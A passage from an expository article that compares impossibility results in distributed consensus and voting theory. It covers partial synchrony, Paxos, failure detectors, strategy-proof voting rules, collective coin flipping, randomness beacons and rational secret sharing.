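Coins could make a difference if unanimity were allowed to fail occasionally. Suppose the three servers always agree on one ranking, perhaps chosen at random. Any ranking contradicts at least one of the three majority preferences: library over park, park over pool, and pool over library. The probabilities of contradicting them therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one preference is contradicted with probability 1/3 or more. If the server that opposes this preference crashes after its last message, then with that probability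 the two correct servers output the opposite of a preference they share. On these inputs, the servers therefore can't guarantee unanimity with probability above 2/3.

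## Can the impossibilities be avoided without chance?

The FLP theorem applies to protocols that must work under every possible schedule, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that must work for every possible profile. In both fields, deterministic procedures become possible if we exclude some schedules or profiles, or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Delays that eventually settle

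Many networks deliver every message within a second most of the time, but few engineers could promise that they always will. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, describe two models of this situation. In one, a bound on delays exists, but the protocol's designer doesn't know it. In the other, the designer knows the bound, but it holds only from some unknown moment on, and earlier messages may be late or lost. After that moment, the bound needs to hold only long enough for the processes to decide.

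A protocol that solves consensus in the second model satisfies agreement and validity even if delays never settle. If two processes decided differently, they would do so after finitely many steps. Delays could still settle after that, so the same disagreement could occur in the second model, which contradicts the protocol's correctness there. The timing assumption is therefore needed only for termination.

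The protocol for crash faults makes each process the leader in turn. With the bank's three servers, one of which may crash, a turn has four steps:

1. Each server tells the leader which values it can accept. It accepts only values that some server started with, and if it has locked a value, it accepts no other.
2. The leader picks a value that at least two servers accept and sends it to everyone. Servers that receive it lock it and confirm.
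3. If the leader receives two confirmations, it decides on the value.
4. The servers tell each other about their locks. A server gives up its lock if it learns of a lock on the other value from a later turn.

Suppose A decides to commit. Then two servers have locked "commit", so at most one can accept "abort", and no later leader can propose "abort". Once delays have settled, step 4 leaves at most one value locked among the working servers, so the next working leader finds a value they all accept and decides on it. All working servers decide within 4(n + 1) rounds after delays settle, which is 16 rounds for three servers.

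Protocols of this type exist if n is greater than 2t for crash faults and greater than 3t for Byzantine faults. Coin-flipping protocols have the same limits in asynchronous networks. Signatures don't improve the Byzantine limit here, although they do in synchronous networks.

The processes' relative speeds must also be bounded. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer had shown in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* that one crash can prevent consensus if either these speeds or message delays have no bound. Dwork and colleagues' protocols still work, with the same limits on faults, if both bounds hold only eventually. DISC's award citation, *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credits their paper with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems".

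*Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) explains Paxos, a consensus protocol that also relies on a leader. To become leader, a server picks a number and requests a promise from the others to ignore proposals with lower numbers. The others also report the latest proposal they have accepted. If a majority promises, the server proposes the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported, or any value if none was reported. The protocol chooses a value once a majority has accepted it.

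Two would-be leaders can block each other forever, preventing a decision even if nobody crashes. Suppose A obtains promises for number 1, but B obtains promises for number 2 before A's proposal arrives, so the servers ignore A's proposal. A then tries again with number 3 before B's proposal arrives, and so on.

Paxos avoids this by having a single leader. Lamport notes that, because of the FLP theorem, a reliable method of electing one must use "either randomness or real time", such as timeouts. If the election fails and two servers try to lead, they may delay the decision but can't cause a disagreement.

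### Lists of suspects

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, ask how much processes need to know about crashes. They give each process a failure detector, which supplies a list of processes that it currently suspects of having crashed. The lists may be wrong, and may differ between processes. Together with a majority of correct processes, two conditions are enough for deterministic consensus:

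- Completeness: eventually, at least one correct process permanently suspects each crashed process.
- Accuracy: eventually, there is some correct process that no correct process suspects.

These conditions allow infinitely many mistakes. Server A could keep adding B to its list and removing it for as long as the system runs, provided every server eventually stops suspecting C. In a companion paper, Chandra, Vassos Hadzilacos and Toueg proved that no weaker detector is enough, because any detector that makes consensus possible gives the servers enough information to construct one that meets both conditions.

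Detectors usually rely on timeouts. Each server regularly announces that it is alive. If A hears nothing from C for a second, it suspects C. If C's message then arrives, A removes C from its list of suspects and waits longer next time. This works if delays eventually settle. No algorithm can guarantee the two conditions in a fully asynchronous network, because that would make deterministic consensus possible there. Assuming a detector that meets them is therefore an indirect way of making an assumption about timing. If the detector never meets its conditions, processes running Chandra and Toueg's protocols may fail to decide, but they will not reach different decisions.

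Aguilera and Toueg (2003), in *Failure Detection and Randomization*, add a rotating leader to Ben-Or's protocol and keep coin flips as a backup. A process with no value to adopt takes the leader's value, or flips a coin if it suspects the leader has crashed. If processes eventually suspect every crashed process, the protocol terminates with probability 1, and it is certain to terminate if the failure detector is also accurate. An optimised version takes only two rounds when there are no crashes or false suspicions. Aguilera and Toueg argue that purely randomised protocols tend to be slow in practice because their speed depends more on luck than on how well the network behaves.

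### Messages in random order

A protocol can also do without coins if the network behaves randomly. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) keeps unbounded delays and Byzantine processes but no longer lets the scheduler choose the order of messages. At each step, the network randomly picks a sender and a receiver with messages pending between them and delivers the oldest of those messages. Each such pair has at least a fixed minimum chance of being picked. Because the network draws pairs instead of individual messages, a Byzantine process cannot influence the order by flooding the network.

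The processes follow deterministic programs. What they can achieve depends on how many of them may be faulty:

| Processes | Validity | Agreement | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 3t + 1 | always | always | with probability 1 |
| n = 2t + 1 | with high probability | with high probability | always |
| n = t + 2 | always, but only covers runs without faulty processes | with high probability | always |

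With 3t + 1 processes, each process broadcasts its value, waits for n − t values and adopts the majority. If all correct processes receive values from the same group, they adopt the same value and can decide. This has a positive probability in every round, so it eventually happens with probability 1.

With 2t + 1 processes, the protocol runs for t + 1 phases of R rounds each. Processes sign the values they receive and pass them on, and at the end they take the majority of the values they have accepted. The protocol works if every correct process hears from every other in each phase. For three servers and a uniform draw among at most nine sender-receiver pairs, the chance that this condition fails in a given phase is at most 6e^(−2R/9), which is less than one in 700 million with 100 rounds per phase.

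Coin flips can't guarantee agreement in an ordinary asynchronous network when a third or more of the processes may be Byzantine, because the scheduler can delay messages between correct processes until they have decided. Partial synchrony doesn't help either, because the processes may have to decide before message delays become bounded. If messages are delivered at random, correct processes are extremely unlikely to be cut off from each other for that long.

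The endless run from the FLP proof is still possible, although its probability is 0, so no protocol can guarantee agreement, validity and termination in every run. With n = t + 2, even the usual validity condition is unattainable. Suppose two of four servers may be Byzantine, A and B start with 0, C and D start with 1, and all four follow the protocol. What A observes is consistent with only A and B being correct, so A must decide 0. Likewise, D must decide 1, because what it observes is consistent with only C and D being correct. If A and D are the two correct servers, these decisions violate agreement.

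The random model still relies on chance, but the chance comes from the network instead of a coin. Danezis and colleagues describe their protocol for 3t + 1 processes in much the same way, and found that they could convert every coin-based protocol they examined like this with minor changes. Their motivation was that asynchronous protocols without a coin had run for long periods on ordinary networks without getting stuck, though they don't claim their model is more realistic than others.

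The choice matters if someone attacks the network. An attacker who controls the order of messages can prevent the protocol for 3t + 1 processes from terminating, but can't make it violate agreement. The protocol for 2t + 1 processes always terminates on time, so the same attacker could make it end in disagreement. Partial synchrony avoids chance because termination is certain once delays settle.

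### Preferences with a single peak

In voting, the closest counterpart to a timing assumption is a restriction on voters' preferences. For example, preferences may be assumed to be single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes an option less the further it lies above or below their favourite.

Suppose three residents set the park's annual budget, and their ideal amounts are 30, 40 and 50 thousand euros. If the town takes the average, the budget is 40 thousand. The resident who wants 30 thousand could claim to want 0, and the average would fall to 30 thousand.

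The median, the middle of the three amounts, is also 40, but nobody can gain by lying about it:

- The resident who wants 30 can report any lower amount, and the median stays at 40. Reporting more than 40 raises it, which makes things worse for this resident.
- The resident who wants 50 can report any higher amount without effect. Reporting less than 40 lowers the median.
- The resident who wants 40 already has the ideal result.

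The same reasoning works for any odd number of voters, even if each voter knows all the other reports. As *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* notes, the median also beats every other amount in a majority vote. The town could adjust the rule by adding fixed votes. With fixed votes at 20 and 35, for instance, the median of all five amounts is 35. Hervé Moulin proved that every anonymous, strategy-proof and Pareto optimal rule that uses only the voters' ideal points is a median with at most n − 1 such fixed votes.

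The guarantee depends on the residents' actual preferences. Suppose the first two residents want 30 and 40, but the third thinks any sum below 50 is wasted, and so likes 50 best, then 0, then 30, then 40. If the third resident honestly reports 50, the budget is 40, but a false report of 0 lowers it to 30. The town can't prevent this by rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked, because that would only force such voters to misreport.

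### Payments

Using money is another way to avoid the impossibility. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, assumes that people can put a monetary value on each outcome and want to maximise that value minus what they pay.

Suppose a town auctions a market stall worth 100 euros to Ann, 70 to Ben and 60 to Carl. If the highest bidder got it for free, everyone would exaggerate. If the winner paid their own bid, Ann would try to bid just over 70. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ann bids 100, pays 70 and is 30 euros better off. Any other bid above 70 would give her the same result, and a bid below 70 would lose her the stall. Ben could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 70 to him. Each bidder does best by bidding honestly because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the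 price.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends this idea to other decisions. It chooses the alternative with the highest total value, and each person pays for the loss that their participation causes to the others. Suppose three residents report these values in euros:

| Resident | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 35 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 45 |

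The library wins. Without resident 1, the pool would have won and been worth 45 to the other two, who value the library at 10. Resident 1 therefore pays the difference, 35. The library would still have won without resident 2 or without resident 3, so they pay nothing.

If resident 2 claimed that the park was worth 51, the park would win with a total of 71. But the other two residents together value the library at 70 and the park at 20, so resident 2 would have to pay the difference of 50 for a park worth 35 to them. In general, a resident's value minus their payment equals the total value of the chosen project to everyone, minus an amount that the resident's report can't change. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise that total.

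The 35 euros can't simply go to the other residents. If they did, resident 3 could claim that the pool was worth 55. The library would still win, but resident 1's bill would rise to 55.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because payments also restrict preferences. An outcome consists of a project and a bill for each resident, and nobody prefers a higher bill. The mechanism gives more influence to people who can pay more, which would be unacceptable in most elections.

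### Weaker promises to voters

Bayesian incentive compatibility leaves the ballots unrestricted but is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. Honesty only has to be a voter's best choice on average, given the voter's beliefs about the other ballots and assuming that the others are honest. A voter may still gain by lying for some sets of ballots.

Repeated plurality, which keeps only the alternatives with the most first places and recounts until one remains, shows the difference. It isn't strategy-proof, but suppose each of the town's five residents considers all six rankings equally likely for each of the others. Counting the possible cases gives these chances:

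| Place on the resident's ballot | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| First | 15/27 |
| Second | 7/27 |
| Third | 5/27 |

Because the rule is neutral, these chances depend only on a project's place on the ballot. A false ballot can only give a better chance to a project the resident likes less, so every resident does best by voting honestly. The rule is deterministic and has no dictator.

This approach also relies on chance, because the residents are uncertain about each other. As with random message order, the guarantee fails once someone knows too much. On the town's original ballots, a library supporter who knew how the others had voted could still gain by putting the pool first.

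A rule might also return a set of winners instead of one. Some such rules are strategy-proof under certain assumptions about how voters compare sets. But the town needs to build one project. If it picks from the set by a fixed rule, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again, and if it draws lots, Gibbard's 1977 theorem applies.

Another proposal accepts that voters can gain by lying but tries to make useful lies hard to find. In 1989, John Bartholdi and colleagues studied a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants a particular alternative to win. Under plurality rule, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, a simple method finds a ballot that achieves this whenever one exists. The voter puts the desired alternative first, then fills each place below it with any alternative that can go there without winning.

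This method doesn't work for some rules, such as the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choices. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a successful ballot under this rule is NP-hard. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists expect, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the election.

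NP-hardness, however, concerns only the worst cases, and only in elections that can grow without limit. With three alternatives, a voter can try all six ballots, and with ten, a computer can quickly check all 3.6 million or so. In larger elections, hard cases may be rare, and a simple method may succeed in most of the others. If so, NP-hardness gives little protection in typical elections. Toby Walsh surveys research on this question, including studies of average cases and of greedy and approximate methods.

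### When chance is necessary

Each of these approaches restricts the environment, weakens the guarantee or does both:

| Approach | Restriction | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Partial synchrony or failure detectors | Delays settle, or suspicions become accurate enough | Nothing |
| Random message order | Nobody controls the order | A small or zero probability of failure |
| Median rule | Preferences are single-peaked | Nothing |
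| Payments | People value outcomes in money and can pay | Nothing |
| Bayesian incentive compatibility | Voters hold certain beliefs | Lies that pay in particular cases |
| Computational difficulty | Voters have limited computing power | Lies that are easy to find in typical cases |

A wrong assumption is easier to detect in Byzantine agreement than in voting. If delays don't settle, the bank's servers keep waiting, and an operator can see that something is wrong. If a resident's preferences aren't single-peaked, the median rule still produces a budget, and nobody can tell from the ballots that one of them was false.

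For agreement, the processes need coins if all of the following are true:

- Delays have no bound, the scheduler can choose any order, and processes have no other information about crashes.
- At least one process may crash partway through the run.
- Agreement and validity must hold in every run.
- Against every scheduler, the protocol must terminate with probability 1.

If termination must also hold in every run, even coin flips aren't enough. In a synchronous network, coin flips can speed up agreement, but processes can agree without them.

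For voting, a rule needs chance if all of these are true:

- At least three alternatives can win, and voters may hold any ranking of them.
- There are no payments, and the rule must produce a single winner.
- No lie may ever pay, whatever the other ballots are.
- No voter may be a dictator.

The rule must then be one of Gibbard's mixtures, such as random dictatorship. Even if all voters are honest, an anonymous and neutral rule may need chance to break ties.

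## Who flips the coin, and can the participants rely on it?

Random dictatorship needs someone to draw a ballot, and protocols with a common coin need someone to flip it. In a town that trusts its mayor, the mayor can draw the ballot. Byzantine agreement has no such trusted party, since any process the others could trust to flip the coin could also make the decision for them. The participants must therefore produce the random result together, even though some of them may cheat.

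Ben-Or and Linial (1985) studied this problem in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*. In the usual model, n players make random choices and send messages that everyone can see. Some of the players are cheats who work together, have unlimited computing power and want a particular result. In every round they can wait for the honest players' messages before choosing their own.

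The players can flip a shared coin by each announcing a random bit. The result is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. This is fair if everyone is honest, but one dishonest player who speaks last can see the other bits and choose the result.

### A coin flip as an election

Ben-Or and Linial treat a coin-flipping protocol as a voting scheme. The players vote 0 or 1 at random, and a rule turns their votes into a result. A player's power over the coin is the Banzhaf value from the theory of voting games, the probability that the player's vote is decisive when everyone else votes at random. This probability is 1 for every player under the odd-or-even rule, while under a dictatorship it is 1 for the dictator and 0 for the rest.

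Suppose 101 players vote and the majority wins. A player is decisive if the other 100 split evenly, which has probability

C(100, 50)/2^100 ≈ 0.08,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 players out of 100. A cheat who votes last gets the desired result in all of these cases and in half of the others, or 54 percent of the time. Larger coalitions do better:

| Cheats among 101 players | Chance of the result they want |
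|---|---|
| 1 | 54 percent |
| 10 | 85 percent |
| 20 | 99 percent |

The number of cheats needed for a large effect grows like √n, because the honest votes typically differ from an even split by an amount that also grows like √n. Among a million players, a thousand cheats would get the result they wanted about 84 percent of the time.

Ben-Or and Linial found more robust rules. In one, players form groups of three, and each group takes a majority vote. The same process repeats on the groups' results until only one remains. This rule withstands on the order of n^0.63 cheaters among n players.

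Another of their rules reduces each player's influence. It divides the players into small groups, and the result is 1 if at least one group votes unanimously for 1. With 110 players in 22 groups of five, the result is 1 with probability 1 − (31/32)^22, or about 0.503. A player is decisive only if the other four group members all vote 1 and no other group is unanimous for 1, which has probability 1/16 × (31/32)^21, or about 0.03. This is less than half the probability in a majority vote of similar size. But five cheats in the same group can force a 1, so low individual influence doesn't protect against coalitions.

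Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved in 1988 that if every player sends one bit and both results are about equally likely, some player has influence at least on the order of (log n)/n. The small-group rule achieves this bound, up to a constant factor, if the group size grows like log n.

Their theorem also shows how cheats can build a coalition. Suppose they want a 1, and extra votes for 1 never make a 1 less likely. If the most influential player always votes 1, the probability of a 1 rises by half that player's influence. The theorem then applies to the remaining players, so the cheats can recruit the most influential of them next, and so on. On the order of n/log n recruits are enough to raise the probability to 99 percent, or to any other level below 100 percent. Rules where an extra vote for 1 can make a 1 less likely are no safer. Miklós Ajtai and Linial proved in 1993 that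 some rules withstand coalitions on the order of n/(log n)², so the exact limit for single bits is still unknown.

Longer messages can keep cheaters from forcing one of the two results. Suppose each of 100 players picks a number from 0 to 99, and the coin shows 0 if anyone picks 0 and 1 otherwise. If all the players are honest, it shows 1 with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. One cheater can force a 0 by picking 0. But ten cheaters who want a 1 can only avoid picking 0, which raises the probability to 0.99^90, or 40 percent.

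Ehud Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a small coalition can always force at least one of the coin's two results. When Dodis (2006) surveyed the field in *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model*, it was still unknown whether a one-round protocol with long messages could withstand a fixed fraction of cheats. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, proved the conjecture and thereby showed that no such protocol exists for large n. However long the messages are, on the order of n/√(log n) cheats can make one of the results almost certain.

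Their proof first builds a coalition to force a 0, adding players who can each noticeably raise the probability of a 0. If such players run out before a 0 is almost certain, the remaining players have little combined influence towards 0, and a coalition of at most √n players can force a 1.

### Electing a leader in several rounds

With more rounds, players can withstand any fixed fraction of cheats below one half. Michael Saks showed why half is the limit. He divided the players into two equal teams, one playing for 0 and the other for 1, and had them send their messages one at a time, which only makes cheating harder. This is a finite game in which both teams see every move and one must win, so one team has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. If the members of that team are cheats, they can therefore force their result against honest players.

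Below this limit, the known protocols with several rounds elect a leader, who then flips the coin. In a protocol by Saks, player 1 hands a baton to a random player, and each player who receives it passes it to a random player who hasn't held it yet. The last player to receive it becomes the leader. Cheats always pass the baton to honest players to eliminate them, but honest players choose at random and so sometimes eliminate a cheat. This protocol tolerates on the order of n/log n cheats.

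Uriel Feige's "lightest bin" protocol, from 1999, tolerates any fixed fraction of cheats below one half. Each player chooses one of two bins at random, and only the players in the emptier bin remain. Suppose there are 700 honest players and 300 cheats, and the honest players split 340 to 360. The cheats want as many of themselves as possible in the emptier bin, but if more than 160 join the 340, that bin holds more than half of all players and is no longer the emptier one. At most 160 cheats can therefore remain with the 340 honest players, so the cheats' share rises from 30 percent to at most 32 percent.

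The players repeat this until few of them are left. With more bins, the number of players falls faster, and the election takes about log* n rounds plus a constant. The term log* n is the number of times you must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For a million players, it is five.

A dishonest participant may still become the leader and choose the result. Dodis counts a protocol as resilient if both results keep at least some fixed positive probability, so the coin may be heavily biased. Such a coin is still good enough for Byzantine agreement. If it shows the value the processes need on only one flip in ten, they need about ten flips on average, instead of two with a fair coin, but they still agree. In an election, a bias of this size would change who is likely to win.

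These protocols also assume that every message reaches all players in the same form. Byzantine processes can send different messages to different recipients, and preventing this is equivalent to solving Byzantine agreement. *Randomized Algorithms for Reliable Broadcast* (Vaikuntanathan, 2009) therefore reworks Feige's method to remove this assumption, then uses it in an agreement protocol that takes on the order of log n rounds.

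An adaptive adversary can defeat all such elections by waiting for the result and then corrupting the leader. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park recount in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* that a majority vote still works against this adversary when up to about √n of the n participants are corrupt. Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol does better, and researchers have since proved this up to logarithmic factors.

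### The leader as a random dictator

Processes that have elected a leader can also skip the coin flip and adopt the leader's value. If t of n processes are faulty, a uniformly random leader is correct with probability (n − t)/n. For four bank servers, one of them Byzantine, this probability is 3/4. This is random dictatorship with processes in place of voters, because each process has a 1/n chance of determining the value the others adopt.

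Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Public Randomness Do Modern Consensus Protocols Need?*, use this method in a synchronous network with fewer than n/3 Byzantine processes. The processes first exchange votes, and those that don't see enough support for one value adopt the value the leader sends. At least two thirds of the processes are correct, so finding a correct leader takes at most 1.5 draws on average.

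The leader has less power than the voter selected in a random dictatorship, where there is only one draw and its result is final. If all the correct processes already have the same value, they keep it whatever the leader sends. If a Byzantine leader sends different values to different processes, the processes don't see enough support for any value in the next vote, so they draw another leader.

A Byzantine leader can also follow the protocol and impose its own value on processes that disagree. The draw picks a Byzantine leader with probability t/n. No protocol can guarantee a lower probability for every possible group of t Byzantine processes, since they can always behave like honest ones. Random dictatorship likewise gives t bribed voters a t/n chance of choosing the winner.

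However, a protocol that elects leaders fairly may be unsuitable for drawing a ballot. Ben-Or and Linial devised one in which nobody cheating alone can raise their own chance of becoming leader. If the town used it, resident 1 would pick one of the other four at random. The resident picked would name resident 1 as leader with probability 1/5, and otherwise name one of the remaining three at random. Each resident would then have a 1/5 chance of becoming leader.

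But voters care about which project wins, not whose ballot decides it. Suppose residents 1 and 2 support the park, residents 3 and 4 the library, and resident 5 the pool, with the park as second choice. Resident 1 picks resident 5 with probability 1/4, and resident 5 can then name a park supporter every time. This raises the park's chance from 2/5 to 8/15 and lowers the library's from 2/5 to 4/15, even though resident 5 submitted an honest ballot.

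No other protocol with public messages can completely prevent this kind of influence. Dodis cites a theorem by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Linial that if an outcome has probability p when everyone is honest, then for every b, some coalition of b players can raise this probability to at least p^(1 − b/n). However the five residents organise their draw, at least one of them could therefore raise the park's chance from 40 percent to at least 0.4^0.8, or 48 percent, though that resident may not want the park.

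### Imperfect coins

All these protocols assume that honest players have fair coins. Physical sources of randomness are rarely that good, because their bits may be biased or depend on each other. Goldwasser and colleagues investigated whether players can still reach agreement with such sources.

Goldwasser and colleagues measure the quality of a source by its min-entropy. A source of k bits has min-entropy m if no string of k bits has a probability above 2^−m. Perfectly random bits have min-entropy k, and they require more than k/2. For example, a block of 100 bits would qualify if no string had a probability above 2^−60.

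No fixed procedure can extract a fair bit from every source of this kind. Any procedure assigns the same bit, say 0, to at least half of all k-bit strings. A source that produces only these strings can have a min-entropy of k − 1, almost the maximum, but the extracted bit is always 0.

Two independent sources are enough, however. For example, if two independent coins each land heads 60 percent of the time, they land on different sides 48 percent of the time, which is much closer to an even chance. If the bits within each source depend on each other, combining the sources requires a more complicated function, but suitable ones exist.

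Goldwasser and colleagues use such functions to adapt any randomised protocol by adding one round. Each process sends a block of bits from its own source to every other process. The recipient combines each block with a new block of its own, then adds up the results bit by bit. A Byzantine process may send a useless block, but a single block from a correct process makes the sum almost perfectly random. In an asynchronous network, a process waits for blocks from t + 1 others, at least one of which is correct. The adapted protocol tolerates as many faults as the original.

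Some agreement protocols need even less. In Feldman and Micali's protocol, only t + 1 correct processes need good coins, as long as all the correct processes follow the protocol. By contrast, Goldwasser and colleagues cite a proof that encryption is impossible if each participant has only one imperfect random source, even if the sources are independent.

The method for agreement also relies on independent sources of randomness. Independence can fail in practice, as it did when 250,000 devices generated the same login keys. Vaikuntanathan's thesis describes a protocol that allows some dependence between the processes' sources, provided each bit remains close to fair when all the others are known. This protocol tolerates fewer faults, and in one example only 0.3 percent of the processes can be faulty.

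### Sealed envelopes

The odd-or-even rule fails because a cheater can see the other bits before choosing. Commit-and-reveal, a cryptographic method, prevents this. Each participant picks a random bit and publishes a commitment to it, which is like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the bit, and the sender can't change it. Once everyone has published a commitment, they all reveal their bits, and the result is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. The result is fair if at least one participant is honest and everyone reveals their bit.

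The last person to open an envelope already knows the result and may refuse. If the others then start again without this person, a cheat gets the desired result with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Three cheats who refuse in turn would succeed with probability 15/16. If the others instead ignored the unopened envelope and counted the remaining bits, a cheat who committed to a 1 and opened last could choose the result every time, because leaving out a 1 reverses it.

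If the town drew its ballot this way, with numbers instead of bits, the fifth resident could wait to open last and refuse to do so whenever the library was going to win. If the town then repeated the draw once, the library would win only if it came up both times, so its chance would fall from 40 percent to 16 percent.

The town could demand a deposit from each participant and keep it if they refuse, but someone who cared enough about the result might be willing to lose the money. Another solution is to have each participant divide their secret number among the others in advance, so that enough of them together can reconstruct it. The slides *Randomized Agreement Protocols* point out that this is difficult to use for producing coins for Byzantine agreement, because checking that everyone has divided their secret properly seems to require Byzantine agreement itself. Feldman and Micali avoided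 this problem by using a weaker form of broadcast.

Standard cryptographic methods can elect a leader without bias if a majority of participants are honest, according to *Game Theoretically Fair Leader Election in O(log log n) Rounds*. The limits on coin flipping with public messages don't apply because cryptography hides honest participants' choices from cheaters with limited computing power.

A third solution is a delay function, a calculation that nobody can speed up much by using more computers. If it takes an hour to turn the revealed numbers into the final result, and participants have ten minutes to open their envelopes, nobody can know the result until every participant has decided whether to open theirs.

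### Public beacons

A group can also use a public beacon, a service that regularly publishes new random strings. Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. A beacon works only if everyone sees the same string and nobody can predict it. Bonneau and colleagues note that blockchains commonly use such randomness to choose leaders and committees, but that beacons are hard to build efficiently. Existing designs use delay functions, need many rounds or messages, or leave some room for manipulation.

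They therefore ask how much randomness a synchronous agreement protocol must take from a beacon, and consider three goals:

- Efficiency: only a small fraction of the processes send messages in any round, and the number of rounds grows more slowly than n.
- Adaptive security: the protocol works even against an adaptive adversary.
- Low beacon use: the protocol needs only on the order of log n random bits from the beacon in total.

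Bonneau and colleagues prove that no protocol can meet all three goals, and they present a protocol for each pair:

| Goals met | How the protocol works | Bits from the beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and adaptive security | The beacon names a new leader and a small committee for each round | more than the order of log n |
| Adaptive security and low beacon use | Everyone sends messages, and the beacon only names leaders | order of log n |
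| Efficiency and low beacon use | A random string published at the start names all leaders and committees | none |

If a protocol uses few random bits, the adversary can guess them. With 1,024 processes, log n is 10, and a guess at 20 bits is correct about once in a million tries. An adversary who guesses correctly knows which processes will send messages in each round and can silence them beforehand.

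The proof uses the strict standard common in cryptography, under which the probability of failure must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n. A guess at 2 log n bits succeeds with probability 1/n², which is too high by that standard, even though it is only one in a million when n is 1,000. The result leaves room for protocols that use fewer bits and are safe enough in practice. Bonneau and colleagues conclude that efficient, adaptively secure protocols need a beacon, but that it can be "relatively lightweight".

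### A draw that voters can check

Processes that use a bad coin keep disagreeing and flip again, but voters can't tell from the result whether a draw was fair. Anyone with access to the ballots can check the result of a deterministic rule by recounting them, but a recount can't show whether a random draw was rigged. Random dictatorship gives the library a 2/5 chance of winning the town's vote, so it could win under either a fair draw or a rigged one. Huang and colleagues' agreement protocol can detect dishonest coin flips statistically because it has a long record of flips to test, but the town votes on this building only once.

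The residents therefore need to check the procedure itself, which a beacon makes possible. The town first announces which future beacon string it will use and how it will turn that string into a ballot number. It then collects the ballots, numbers them without names and publishes the list. When the string appears, anyone can repeat the calculation. With five ballots, the town could read the string as a number, divide it by 5 and use the remainder. The string should be long so that each ballot has a nearly equal chance. An 8-bit string has 256 possible values, of which 52 leave a remainder of 0 but only 51 leave each of the others.

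The order of these steps matters. If officials knew the string before numbering the ballots, they could give the winning number to any ballot they liked. If an official who opposed the library could choose between two beacon strings after seeing both, that official could reduce the library's chance from 40 percent to 16 percent, as the fifth resident could by refusing to open an envelope.

A biased draw, like one announced in advance, makes random dictatorship lose its anonymity but gives voters no reason to lie. An official who could see the ballots and control the draw would have much more power, since they could choose any project that at least one resident ranked first.

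Publishing complete rankings could also help someone buy votes. Ten alternatives can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so a briber could tell each voter to put a chosen alternative first and the rest in an order unique to that voter, then check the published list for that ballot. Random dictatorship uses only first choices, so the town can avoid this by publishing only those.

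## What if participants may be both faulty and self-interested?

So far, one bank has owned all three servers, and a correct server runs its program. Suppose instead that three banks each own one server. A server may still crash, but a working one may also depart from the protocol if its owner gains by it. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Byzantine Game Theory*, describe a standard for such systems called BAR fault tolerance, after Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants. Under this standard, a protocol must withstand some Byzantine participants and give the rational ones enough reason to follow it.

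Most work on this problem aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only their own strategy. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, because honesty only has to be the best response when the others follow the protocol.

### Sharing a secret

Suppose A, B and C each hold a share of a secret number, and they need all three shares to work out the secret. In Adi Shamir's method, the secret is the height of a random parabola at 0, and each share is another point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but two give no information about its height at 0. A, B and C are supposed to announce their shares at the same moment.

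Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume that everyone wants to learn the secret and, secondarily, wants as few others as possible to learn it. If B and C announce their shares, A learns the secret whether or not A announces too, and staying silent keeps it from B and C. If B or C stays silent, A can't learn the secret, and announcing a share could only help someone else. Silence is therefore never worse for A and sometimes better. The same is true for B and C, so nobody announces a share.

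Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to reveal anything in the last round, because nobody can respond to it. Since nobody will reveal anything then, the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague prove that no mechanism with a known limit on its running time works, provided that participants rule out inferior strategies step by step in this way. They note that the result doesn't hold under some other standards of rational play.

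Their solution is to hide which attempt will succeed. In a simple version, each participant secretly tosses a coin, announces their share only if it lands heads, and afterwards reveals the coin. If they don't all learn the secret and nobody has cheated, they receive new shares of the same secret and try again. Suppose A's coin lands heads but A stays silent. With probability 1/4, B and C both announce their shares, and A alone learns the secret. Otherwise A learns nothing, and the others notice the missing share and stop for good. If A values everyone learning the secret at 1 and nobody learning it at 0, A gains by cheating only if A values learning it alone at more than 4.

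This version is flawed because, if exactly two coins land heads, the participant with tails receives both missing shares without cheating and has no reason to continue.

Halpern and Teague fix this by having the participants first find out whether the number of heads is odd, without showing each other their coins. Each coin now shows 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, and all sums ignore carries, so 1 + 1 = 0. A finds the total like this:

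1. C splits its coin into two random bits that add up to it, and gives one to A and the other to B.
2. B adds its own coin to the bit from C and sends A the result.
3. A adds this to its own bit from C, which gives the sum of B's and C's coins but reveals neither. A then adds its own coin.

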